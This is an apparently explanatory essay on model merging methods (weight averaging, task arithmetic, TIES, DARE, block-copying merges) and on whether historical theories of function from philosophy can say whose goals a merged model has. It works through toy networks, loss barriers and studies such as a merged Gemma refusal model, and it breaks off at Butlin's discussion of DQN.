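# Whose goals does a merged AI model have? Attributing goals when several training histories are combined

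## Merged models and the question of whose goals they have

Model merging combines two or more trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts to shape what a network does. Merging requires no further training, and the merged model takes no more computation to run than one of the original networks. But it complicates the old problem of how to determine a thing's purpose or goals. Some philosophers of biology and mind hold that these depend on the selection or learning that produced the thing. A merged model is the product of several separate training histories, which may have favored different goals.

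*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. The researchers made two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google language model with about a billion weights. They trained one copy to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, on a scale from 0 to 3. They trained the other to refuse harmful requests, including "jailbreaks", which are worded to get past a model's safeguards. Then they averaged the two sets of weights equally.

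| Model | Harm grades correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Copy trained to grade | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Copy trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Average of the two copies | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model kept most of the refusing copy's behavior but lost most of the grading copy's ability, scoring below random guessing among the four grades. Suppose a user sends it a dangerous medical prompt and it refuses. The refusal is correct by the refusing copy's training but an error by the grading copy's, which called for the number 3. Whether the merged model has malfunctioned seems to depend on which training counts, and the average weighted both equally.

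### Training, fine-tuning and checkpoints

Training sets a network's weights through an enormous number of small corrections. For each one, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the target, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A long first round on general text produces a general-purpose language model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that starts from already trained weights and uses narrower material. It can train the model to imitate example answers, as in the Gemma case, or it can use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring program rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

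A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some moment. Merging requires only checkpoints, so a person can merge two downloaded models without having their training data or knowing much about what either one's training rewarded. The base model is the network that the parents were fine-tuned from. It may itself have been fine-tuned earlier, as Gemma-3-1B-IT was.

Fine-tuning doesn't have to change every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that freezes the base weights and trains only a small addition to them, called a low-rank adapter. Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers. For such a table W, LoRA learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W, so the fine-tuned table is W + BA. If B has four columns and A has four rows, fewer than 100,000 numbers are enough to update a 12,288 by 12,288 table, which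 has about 151 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this reduced the checkpoint for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adapters suit merging well because an adapter is the change that fine-tuning made, already separated from the base.

### The arithmetic of merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Write θᵢ for the full list of weights of parent i and λᵢ for its mixing weight, the share it gets:

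merged = Σ λᵢ·θᵢ, where no λᵢ is negative and together they add up to 1.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) gave this technique its popular name in *Model soups*. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, 72 times on one task with different training settings. Averaging all 72 models produced a model that scored 79.97%, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. An average that included only models that improved its accuracy on held-out images reached 81.03%. All 72 models had learned the same task, so there was no reason to ask whose goal the merged model had.

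That changed when researchers began to average parents with different rewards. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, to summarise news. One reward favoured complete summaries and the other favoured factual ones. Raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually traded one quality for the other. An intermediate merge scored about as well on both as a model trained directly on the average of the two rewards, although the merged model never had that training.

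Averaging works far better when the parents share a base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, attribute this to the lack of a fixed order among the units in a layer. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from scratch therefore tend to keep similar skills in different places, and averaging them mixes unrelated weights. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly preserves each unit's role. It also keeps the parents close together, which limits how much averaging can hurt. On any one measure of error, the merged model's error can exceed the parents' mean error by at most L/8 times the squared distance between the parents, where L is a limit on how sharply the error surface curves. Because this bound applies to one measure at a time, it doesn't determine which measure a merged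 model ought to meet when its parents were trained on different ones.

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced, works on the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from a parent's gives that parent's task vector, and the merge adds scaled task vectors back to the base:

τᵢ = θᵢ − base, and merged = base + Σ αᵢ·τᵢ.

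Ilharco and colleagues mostly used a single coefficient for the whole sum, which they chose by testing on held-out data. Later work such as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses a separate αᵢ for each task vector.

If a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.70 in parent A and 0.40 in parent B, the even average is 0.55. The two task vectors have the entries +0.20 and −0.10 for this weight, and adding half of each to 0.50 also gives 0.55. Whenever the coefficients add up to 1, the base model drops out of the sum and task arithmetic reduces to averaging, the form that *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses. If both coefficients are 1, however, the result is 0.70 + 0.40 − 0.50 = 0.60, so the calculation subtracts the weight of the base model, the ancestor that both parents share.

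A parent model's contribution can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. The edited model's history therefore includes training that favoured toxicity, and that training is the reason the model is less toxic. Any theory that derives goals from history has to account for subtracted parents, so it can't simply hold that a model inherits what its ancestors' training favoured.

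Two refinements are designed to keep task vectors from interfering with one another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduces TIES, which discards the small changes in each task vector, picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, which deletes a random share p of each parent's changes, sometimes 90% or more, and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate before merging.

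Task vectors also help explain the Gemma result. Choudhary and colleagues found that the two vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the two trainings did not simply cancel each other. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer, so with equal mixing weights, refusal training changed the merged model much more than grading training did. Length may not fully explain the result. When the team cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples, the same number as the grading data, the refusal changes shrank, but the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Merging does not always cause such a loss. Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors for image recognition and kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average. A parent's mixing weight is therefore a poor measure of how much of its behaviour survives.

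Another kind of merge copies whole blocks of weights from one parent or another instead of averaging them. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) describes MergeKit, widely used software that can stack layers from several models into a new and often larger one, a practice nicknamed FrankenMerging. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) copied blocks between two 671-billion-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models contain "routed experts", sub-networks, only a few of which switch on for any given piece of text. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, has the routed experts of R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, and takes everything else from V3-0324, which answers directly. It performed about as well as R1 while writing roughly 40% less.

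Every weight in such a model comes from a single parent, so one can trace the history of each block exactly. Averaged weights generally come from more than one parent. But even a perfect record of the blocks doesn't settle whose goals the whole model has, because R1's experts now take their inputs from layers they were never trained with.

Companies also merge larger models that use tools and act over many steps, which are more plausible candidates for having goals in a serious sense than a billion-weight model that grades prompts. *Command A* (2025), a technical report, describes how Cohere built a language model for businesses. Cohere fine-tuned six specialists, including one each for code, mathematics and safety, and merged them. It then trained six more from the result by reinforcement learning and related methods, merged those, and finished with another round of training. In *From Production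 Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues trained three copies of a model, each with a different reward: following instructions, calling software tools correctly, or general quality. The merged model handles 116 million requests a month.

Developers sometimes merge models because their training aims conflict. When a model is trained on several rewards at once, the rewards can interfere with each other; in one trial, instruction-following improved while tool use fell below where it had started. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) notes that leading developers often train specialists and then combine them, but that merging often gives weaker results than they want. One alternative is to train a single student model to learn from the specialists.

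### The heart and Swampman

On the historical view, which philosophers also call etiological, a thing's functions or goals depend on the selection or learning that produced it. Hearts, the stock example, pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and leave offspring with similar hearts. Pumping is the heart's function because it explains why hearts exist today. This view makes good sense of malfunction, since a diseased heart that cannot pump has the same ancestry and therefore the same function. The rival present-facts view goes by current behaviour, internal mechanism or use, so it has to find another sense in which the diseased heart is failing. Learning can take the place of natural selection in the historical account. Training keeps the changes that raised a reward or reduced an error, so a historical theorist can say that a trained network's function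 is to do whatever its training favoured.

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that has been a problem for such views ever since. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroying Davidson's body and, by coincidence, turning a dead tree nearby into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and carries on writing philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts. It cannot recognise a friend, because it has never met anyone before, and its words mean nothing, because it never learned them. Davidson was concerned with meaning, but the case also applies to function. If function requires a history of selection, Swampman's heart has no function, even though it pumps perfectly. Many people find this hard to accept, and defenders of the historical view have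 replies.

A merged model poses a different puzzle from Swampman because it has too much history rather than too little. Swampman resembles Davidson by accident, whereas each number in a merged model depends, by an explicit formula, on numbers that training produced. The historical theorist therefore cannot dismiss the merged model as having no past, but also cannot simply read its goals off that past, because its parents were trained for different things. Ordinary organs don't raise this problem. A heart has countless ancestors, but selection favoured pumping throughout, so it makes no difference which ancestor one asks about.

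Someone could object that the merged model is a Swampman after all, because training never adjusted the averaged weights themselves or rewarded that network's own outputs. If only selection on the thing itself counts, a freshly merged model has no history of the right kind. But this standard looks too strict for the historical theorist's own examples. A newborn animal's heart has a function by descent, even though selection has not yet acted on that animal. If descent counts, the merged model has a history through the models it was merged from, and the problem of several lines of descent returns.

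### Parts and wholes, by-products and novelties

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing the functions of a system's parts with the goals of the whole system. A goal is an outcome that the whole system acts to bring about. For example, an animal's goal at some moment may be to reach water, while its heart's function is to pump blood. A block of weights or an adapter can likewise have a function, perhaps to make refusals more likely, and can malfunction by failing to do so. Someone could know what every block copied into the Chimera model was supposed to do in its original model and still not know what goals the merged model has, if it has any.

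Untrained behaviour needs similar care, because papers use the word "emergent" for two different things. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) uses it for behaviour that fine-tuning produced but did not target. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. This is by-product behaviour, like the thump of the heart. It has a causal history in the parent, although training never selected it. Klagges and colleagues also use the word for traits that appear as the proportions of a merge change. A parent already had some of these traits. A trait that no parent had is new behaviour, and it is a harder case for the historical view, because there is no ancestor in which training could have favoured it or produced it as a by-product. Cancelled behaviour is the opposite, behaviour that at least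 one parent had and the merged model lacks. The grading skill in the Gemma average comes close to that.

A merged model's internal workings can also be new. Choudhary and colleagues searched each model for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that it needed. The averaged model's refusals were of a familiar kind, but eight of the 104 heads became necessary in it although neither parent had needed them. The search finds one workable set of heads per model and others may exist, so this is only a hint that averaging reorganised the computation.

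A model's training history can play two roles in an argument about its goals. It may be part of what makes a goal the model's own, just as coming from the right printing press is part of what makes a banknote genuine, so that even a perfect forgery is still a forgery. Or it may only be evidence of the model's goals, just as a dog's pedigree is evidence of its temperament, which a week with the dog can overturn. The difference matters for merging because different parents can have the same average. For example, 0.70 and 0.40 average 0.55, as do 0.60 and 0.50. Two merged models with identical weights could therefore have different goals if history makes goals what they are, but not if history is only evidence, at least while people use the models in the same way. For the Gemma average, someone who treats history as evidence will conclude from the 12.7% that the grading copy's training has become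 a bad guide to what this model does. Someone who thinks history constitutes goals can accept the same number and say that the model is still supposed to grade but usually fails.

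## What weight arithmetic can create, cancel and conceal

Averaging can produce behaviour that neither parent has, even in a network with only two weights. In the network y = w1·w2·x, the input x passes through two layers, each of which multiplies it by one weight. The network's behaviour depends only on the product w1·w2, but merging averages w1 and w2 separately, and the product of two averages usually differs from the average of two products.

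### Three merges by hand

| Parents | Parents' outputs | Average | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 and 0 | (1, 1) | x |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | x and x | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (3, 1) and (−1, 1) | 3x and −x | (1, 1) | x |

In the first merge, each parent has a zero among its weights and outputs 0 whatever the input. Their average outputs its input unchanged, which neither parent did. In the second merge, both parents output x, because two negative weights multiply to a positive, but the merged model always outputs 0, so averaging has cancelled a behaviour the parents shared. In the third merge, the parents give different outputs, and the merged model outputs their mean.

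One formula covers all three. Let d be half the difference between the parents, so that the parents are θ + d and θ − d and their average is θ. Then:

merged output = mean of the parents' outputs − d1·d2·x

In the first merge, d is (1, −1), so the formula adds x to a mean of 0. In the second, d is (1, 1), so it subtracts x from a mean of x. In the third, d is (2, 0), so the mean is unchanged. The parents' behaviour isn't enough to determine d. If (4, 0) replaces (0, 2) in the first merge, both parents still output 0, but their average is now (3, 0), which outputs 0 instead of x.

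Ordinary training could produce such parents. Suppose the base model is (2, 2), which outputs 4x, and two developers each want it to output 0. One trains only w2 and arrives at (2, 0), and the other trains only w1 and arrives at (0, 2). Both models output 0, but their average outputs x, which is left over from the 4x that both developers removed. If they add their full task vectors to the base instead, they get (0, 0), which outputs 0. The second pair could come from two runs that start with both weights near zero and learn to copy the input. A run that starts with slightly positive weights ends at (1, 1), and one that starts with slightly negative weights ends at (−1, −1).

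### Many possible pasts for the same weights

Nobody can tell from the weights (1, 1) which merge produced them, or whether there was a merge at all, since training a single network to copy its input can also produce them. The same is true of networks of any size, because for any weights θ and any list of changes d, θ + d and θ − d average to θ. Every network therefore has infinitely many possible pairs of parents, and allowing three parents or unequal mixing weights adds more possibilities.

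Behaviour is an even worse guide, because the weight pairs (1, 1), (4, ¼) and (−1, −1) all output x. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) lists several sources of this redundancy in large networks. Swapping units leaves the output unchanged, and so does scaling one layer up and the next one down to match.

Someone who has the suspected parents of a merged model can still average them and compare the result with the model, and a match across a billion weights would hardly be a coincidence. Most of the mathematically possible parents can also be ruled out, because they would be useless networks that nobody would have trained. But identifying the parents requires outside records or candidate models, so two people who disagree about a model's ancestry can't settle the matter by examining its weights alone.

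### The term that belongs to neither parent

A standard approximation shows where the surprises come from in networks too large to multiply out by hand. Let f be the network's output on some fixed input. Let g be the list of rates at which f changes as each weight moves away from the base model. Let H, the Hessian, be the table of rates at which those rates themselves change. Up to second order, the output of a merge with coefficients α and β is:

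f(base + α·τA + β·τB) ≈ f(base) + α·gᵀτA + β·gᵀτB + ½α²·τAᵀHτA + ½β²·τBᵀHτB + αβ·τAᵀHτB

The first term is the base model's output. Two terms involve only parent A, and two involve only parent B. The last term, the cross term, contains both task vectors and vanishes if either coefficient is zero, so testing either parent alone, at any strength, can't reveal it.

For the two-weight network the expansion is exact. If τA = (a1, a2) and τB = (b1, b2), then τAᵀHτB equals (a1·b2 + a2·b1)·x. With (0, 0) as the base, where g is zero, and both coefficients at ½, the first two merges break down as follows:

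| Parents | A's own terms | B's own terms | Cross term | Merged output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | x | x |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | ¼x | ¼x | −½x | 0 |

The cross term produces all of the new behaviour in the first merge. In the second, each parent at half strength contributes ¼x, so dilution alone would have halved the output. The cross term cancels the remaining half.

The breakdown depends on the choice of base. If the base is (2, 2), the first merge consists of 4x from the base, −2x from each parent and a cross term of x. If the base is (1, 1), the cross term is only ½x, and the base already outputs x, so the merge restores a behaviour that both parents had lost. That behaviour counts as new if the merged model is compared only with its parents, but not if it is compared with its whole ancestry.

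H has an entry for every pair of weights, so computing it for a real model is impractical. *MAP* (2024) avoids this by treating each task's score as a quadratic function of the mixing coefficients. For two tasks, it tests merged models at about 20 settings of the coefficients and fits the function, including a cross term, to the results.

In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured the interaction directly in language models. They recorded how each of two task vectors alone changed the model's scores for the next word, added the two changes, and compared the sum with the change in the merged model. They expressed the difference as a percentage of the merged model's total change from the base. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a coding task vector's interaction was at most 0.5% with a random change of the same size, 2.5% with a mathematics task vector and 8.5%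 with a safety one. The highest figure, 9.3%, came from two coding task vectors that differed only in the random seed of their training.

The team had expected that last figure to be among the lowest, but the two-weight network shows how it can be higher. Starting from (0, 0), adding the task vector (1, 1) once gives an output of x. Adding it twice gives weights of (2, 2) and an output of 4x, whereas the two separate effects sum to 2x. The difference of 2x is the cross term, and it arises even though the parents are identical. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) uses disagreement between task vectors as a proxy for interference. By that measure identical task vectors don't interfere at all, so disagreement between weights is a different quantity from interaction between their effects.

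Tests can also miss the interaction. Zhu and colleagues found that the code-and-safety merge interacted about six percentage points more than the code-and-mathematics merge on coding prompts, but they found no difference on mathematics prompts. On a public set of coding prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 when the team put the same prompts in the instruction template used in fine-tuning, and grew to 12.5 in a chat template that the fine-tuning had never used. The familiar template greatly increases each task vector's own effect, so the interaction becomes a much smaller share of the total. People usually test merged models with formatted prompts, so they can miss an interaction that plain prompts would reveal.

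The cross term does not explain every failed merge. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Zhu (2026) computed its counterpart inside merged language models, layer by layer. The calculation takes the merged model's internal state, subtracts the states that each task vector produces alone, and adds back the base model's state. When Zhu erased this quantity in models whose performance had collapsed after merging, performance did not recover, so the damage came from the changes that each task vector makes separately. The ¼x terms above are a small example of loss without interaction, although dilution may not be what ruined Zhu's models.

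### When the parents' contributions separate

Under some conditions each parent's contribution stays where its training put it. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, named the relevant condition weight disentanglement. It assumes that the tasks use separate sets of inputs. On inputs from task t, the merged model must behave as if only task t's vector had been added to the base:

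f(x; base + Σ αᵢ·τᵢ) = f(x; base + αₜ·τₜ)

On inputs that belong to none of the tasks, it must behave like the base model.

A network with four weights and two inputs, y = w1·w2·x1 + w3·w4·x2, can meet this condition. Suppose parent A's training changed only w1 and w2, on examples where x2 is 0, and parent B's changed only w3 and w4, on examples where x1 is 0. The cross term is then always zero, and neither parent's changes affect the outputs on the other's examples. A zero cross term alone is not sufficient, however. The one-weight network y = w·x never has one, but any change to w changes the output for every non-zero input.

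Real networks meet the condition approximately at best. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the task vectors of eight image-recognition tasks to a small version of CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%, which was 76.5% of what the eight specialists achieved on their own tasks. The team then fine-tuned a linearised version of the network, whose output changes in proportion to its weights. That merged model kept 85.4% of the specialists' accuracy. Interference was low close to the base model and rose when the task vectors' coefficients exceeded 1. Networks with random weights showed no disentanglement, so the property comes from the base model's training.

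Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, within the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if different tasks rely on entirely different internal features. They note that this condition rarely holds in practice because tasks share features. They reduce this overlap with a fine-tuning penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards right angles with one another.

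If disentanglement held perfectly, one could trace the merged model's behaviour on each input to a single parent. But disentanglement would not help with the averaged Gemma model from the previous section, because a dangerous medical prompt belongs to the inputs of both parents, and the definition assumes that the parents' inputs do not overlap.

### Straight paths and loss barriers

Researchers have also studied how a merged model's error changes as the mixing weight λ shifts gradually from one parent to the other. The merged models lie on a straight line in weight space, (1 − λ)·θA + λ·θB. The parents have linear mode connectivity if the error along this line never rises above the average of the parents' own errors, weighted in the same proportion. A rise above that average is a loss barrier, and its height is the largest excess along the line.

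The first two toy merges both have barriers. Both (2, 0) and (0, 2) correctly output 0, but their midpoint outputs x. A bent path through (0, 0) avoids this error. Both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correctly output x, but every path between them includes an error, because each weight has to pass through zero on its way from 1 to −1. A second pair of weights, with its own product added to the output, would make an error-free path possible, because it could copy x to the output while the first pair changed sign.

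The barrier between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is also not evidence that the parents behave differently. Reversing both signs in one parent makes it a copy of the other without changing its behaviour, and this removes the barrier. Large networks have similar symmetries, so a researcher who finds a barrier first has to check whether rearranging one parent's units would remove it.

Two experiments from 2022 and 2023 tested whether barriers separate networks that perform the same task by relying on different cues. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues added a box, three pixels on a side, to photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The box's position gave away the correct class. One network trained with the boxes and came to rely on them, while another trained without them and learned to recognise the objects. The team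 found curved low-error paths between the two networks but no straight one, even after matching up their units. Error no longer stayed low along the curved paths when the team moved the boxes at random or swapped the photographs behind them.

The same team tested whether fine-tuning could stop the network from relying on the box. After fine-tuning on photographs without boxes at a small or medium learning rate (the size of each correction), the network usually still relied on the box, and a straight path still connected its new weights to the old ones. In a related test, the team trained a network on photographs of which 60% had boxes, then fine-tuned it on 2,500 without them. When they replaced a photograph but left the box in place, the network still chose the class indicated by the box in 83.4% of cases. A method that deliberately created a barrier between the old and new weights and penalised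 reliance on the box reduced that figure to 8.75%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy on photographs without boxes was nearly the same under both methods, at 75.7% and 74.1%.

From results like these, Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if no symmetry can remove the barrier between two networks, the networks rely on different cues. For a simple network with one hidden layer, they proved a limited form of the converse, that networks relying on cues of different complexity must have a barrier between them. Networks that use different cues of similar complexity may have no barrier, so a smooth path between two parents doesn't prove that they work in the same way.

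Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between networks that nobody had deliberately trained to rely on different cues. They studied 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies shared a base model and training data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. The team used 512 test examples to measure the error at regular steps along the line between the weights of every pair. The copies fell into two groups, with low barriers inside each group and high ones between them.

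The smaller group, with 12 copies, tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. The two groups had almost the same average accuracy on ordinary examples, at 84.4% and 83.9%. The gap was much wider on trick examples such as "The dog scared the cat" followed by "The dog was scared by the cat", where the words match but the conclusion is false. The larger group got 30.1% of these right and the smaller group 9.6%.

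The pattern varied across tasks and models. The 100 copies trained to spot duplicate questions again formed two groups, but the groups differed by only about one point on the trick examples. Among the 48 copies trained to judge grammar, only one stood apart from the rest. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained for longer, had barriers of similar size but no clear groups. Juneja and colleagues also found that plain distance between the weights sorted the copies about as well as their preferred measure of barriers did, so distance may be part of the explanation.

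Both studies used small classifiers and are now mainly of historical interest. Yao and colleagues have since found curved low-error paths between independently trained image generators and between models that match pictures with captions.

Neither experiment measured goals. Relying on a box or on word overlap is a way of performing a task, and two systems can pursue the same outcome by different means. Barriers also don't correspond to differences in what training favoured. All 100 BERT copies learned from the same examples with the same measure of error, yet some pairs average badly. The news-summarising models of Rame and colleagues had different rewards and averaged smoothly. Using the presence or absence of a barrier to judge whether two parents had the same purpose would therefore give the wrong answer in both cases.

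### Predicting which merges will work

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a merged model's accuracy can be predicted before the merge. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image-recognition tasks and merged all 190 pairs of the resulting models using five methods. For each pair they took 28 measurements, such as the distance between the task vectors, and fitted a weighted sum of them to predict the merged model's accuracy. On pairs that included a task left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy averaged between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the method and the size of the network. Even at 0.70, the predictions account for only about half of the variation in accuracy.

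The most consistent warning sign was a large distance between the two models' gradients, the weight changes that would reduce each model's own error. Such pairs tended to merge badly under every method. Other signs varied by method, and the lists of the five most useful measurements overlapped by only 64% on average. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that how well a model merges is not a fixed trait, because it also depends on the partner and the merging method.

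*Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) makes predictions from a first-order approximation of the models' outputs. With six tasks there are 57 possible merges of two or more models, and the method ranked them in nearly the order of their actual accuracy. But success with one kind of model may not carry over to another. Zhu and colleagues found that simple summaries of the weights and training data failed to predict which new pairs of language-model tasks would interact.

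A forecast also needs a definition of success. Zhou and colleagues divide the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the parent trained for it, then average the two fractions. By a similar calculation, the averaged Gemma model scored 54%, because it kept about 16% of the grading copy's accuracy and 92% of the refusing copy's refusals. A model that kept 54% of each would score the same, because the researchers chose to weight both parents' tasks equally.

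## How historical theories ground functions and goals

Scoring a merged model requires someone to choose a standard of success, but historical theories of function offer a standard based on a thing's past, which nobody has to choose. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) contrasts glaciers with living things. A glacier changes its surroundings but cannot do so well or badly, whereas a heart can work well or badly. On a historical theory, this difference lies in where hearts came from. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of past can supply such a standard, and they developed most of their theories for organs and instincts, long before anyone trained a large neural network.

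### From consequences to copies

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. For example, cats have sharp, curved claws because such claws catch mice. Philosophers call this pattern a consequence etiology. Later cats have these claws because earlier cats caught mice with theirs, so the explanation isn't circular, even though effects come after their causes.

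Wright's proposal counts too many effects as functions. In 1976 Christopher Boorse, another American philosopher, described a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Under Wright's proposal, poisoning people would be the leak's function, but it is not. Later theorists therefore limited the kinds of process that can give something a function.

| Philosopher | What selection acts on | Which process counts | When a function begins |
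|---|---|---|---|
| Larry Wright | Anything whose effects help explain its presence | Any process of that kind | As soon as the effects help keep the thing there |
| Ruth Millikan | Items copied from earlier items | Copying that continues because earlier items had the effect | With the first copies that owe their existence to the effect |
| Karen Neander | Types of trait, through the genes behind them | Natural selection | Once selection has favoured those genes for the effect |
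| Peter Godfrey-Smith | Copied traits | Selection in the recent past | As for Neander, but the function can lapse |
| Justin Garson | Traits, and also things that last without being copied | Reproducing more, or lasting longer, than others in a population | Once the effect has given the thing that advantage |
| Nicholas Shea | Tendencies to produce some outcome | Natural selection, learning from feedback, or helping an organism survive | Once one of these has made the tendency stable |

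Millikan's theory starts with copying. Roughly, one thing reproduces another in some respect if the original caused the match between them, so that a different original would have produced a correspondingly different copy. A photocopy reproduces a letter's wording in this sense. Two people who happen to type the same sentence have not reproduced each other's wording, because neither caused the match. Downloading a checkpoint clearly meets the condition. Averaging two models evenly meets it only loosely, because raising a parameter by 0.10 in one parent raises the merged value by 0.05.

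Copies form families, and an item in a family has the function of producing an effect if three conditions hold. First, some of the item's ancestors produced that effect. Second, they did so partly because of a feature that things without the effect tended to lack. Third, this link between feature and effect helps explain why the item exists. Hearts fit this account indirectly, because they are built by copied genes whose function is to build hearts. A child's heart is not itself a copy of its mother's, since a scar on hers would not reappear on the child's.

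An item can have a function that it seldom performs. Rabbits often escape predators and often get eaten, but only the escapes help explain why rabbits have the legs they do. Millikan therefore bases her standard on the conditions in which ancestors succeeded, not on what happens on average.

She also allows for derived functions, which new things get from whatever made them. A caddis fly larva, for example, builds a case out of small stones. Selection never acted on those stones, and no earlier larva built that exact case, but the case still has a function because the larva's building mechanism has the function of making such cases. A trained network might get functions in the same way from the training procedure that produced it.

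Neander (1991) stays closer to biology, defining a trait's function as whatever traits of that type did to help an organism's ancestors and their kin pass on their genes, provided that this led natural selection to favour the genes behind the trait. Godfrey-Smith adds that the selection must be recent, so a wing can lose the function of flight some time after a species of bird stops flying. For a network, his restriction would seem to make later training matter more than earlier training, although philosophers still disagree about what "recent" means.

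Garson's version is the most useful for networks because it doesn't require copying. Neurons don't reproduce, but some connections in a brain outlast others because of what they do, and Garson thinks this is enough to give them functions. Likewise, when an infant learns that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a quiet cry does, it acquires a behaviour with a new function.

The difficulty is that hard rocks on a beach also outlast soft ones, and a rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that functions arise only in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Critics pointed out that rocks grinding together in a tumbler also affect one another's chances of lasting. He now adds that the members must affect one another by using a shared resource, as animals do at a water hole.

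On this theory, one thing can have conflicting functions. Evolution gave the brain's reward system the function of pursuing food and sex, but in an addict, learning may have given it the function of pursuing cocaine. Some critics count such conflicts against the theory. Garson accepts them, and points out that selection on individuals and selection on groups can already pull a trait in opposite directions. Anyone who shares his view need not assume that a network with several histories has one consistent function.

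Shea traces functions to several processes that can make a tendency stable because of its results, and he uses them to say quite precisely what a system's task is. Frogs, for example, snap at small, dark, flying things. This habit persisted because the things were usually food, so a frog that catches a drifting speck has failed, even though it responded as frogs normally do.

In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues doubt that selected effects explain as much as these theories require. Their main example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches are aggressive and drive black-headed ones from nesting holes, while black-headed finches put more effort into raising their young. Wild populations settle at about three black heads to one red, because aggression is less beneficial when more birds are aggressive.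 By the standard definitions, the function of the red heads' aggression is to win nests, but that doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds are red-headed.

Even whether the red-headed birds' aggression has a function can depend on how the population reached its final mix of red and black heads. If a few black-headed birds had joined an all-red population, red-headed birds would have done worse than black-headed ones until only one bird in four was red-headed. Selection would never have favoured their aggression, so it would have no function, although the final mix would be the same. Training raises a similar worry, because whether a change to one weight reduces a network's error depends on all its other weights. A list of what each change was good for could therefore leave out much of the explanation.

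### From functions to goals

Having a function, as a heart does, is not enough to have a goal. Butlin tries to supply what is missing, starting from the work of the American philosopher Fred Dretske. For Dretske, a system acts when it has learned to respond to one of its own internal states, partly because that state correlates with something in the world. For example, a bird can learn to eat red pellets. Seeing a red pellet puts its visual system into a certain state, and because pecking then turns out well, the link between that state and pecking grows stronger.

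Butlin objects that an image classifier qualifies too. AlexNet, a network from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It outputs "panda" in response to an internal pattern that correlates with pandas, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. In training, each photograph came with its correct label, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which photograph came next, so it could never have learned to give one answer for the sake of a later one.

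Reinforcement learning differs in both respects. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN sees the screen and any change in the score, but nobody tells it the correct move, and its moves affect what it sees next. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move it adjusts that estimate in proportion to this error:

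R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

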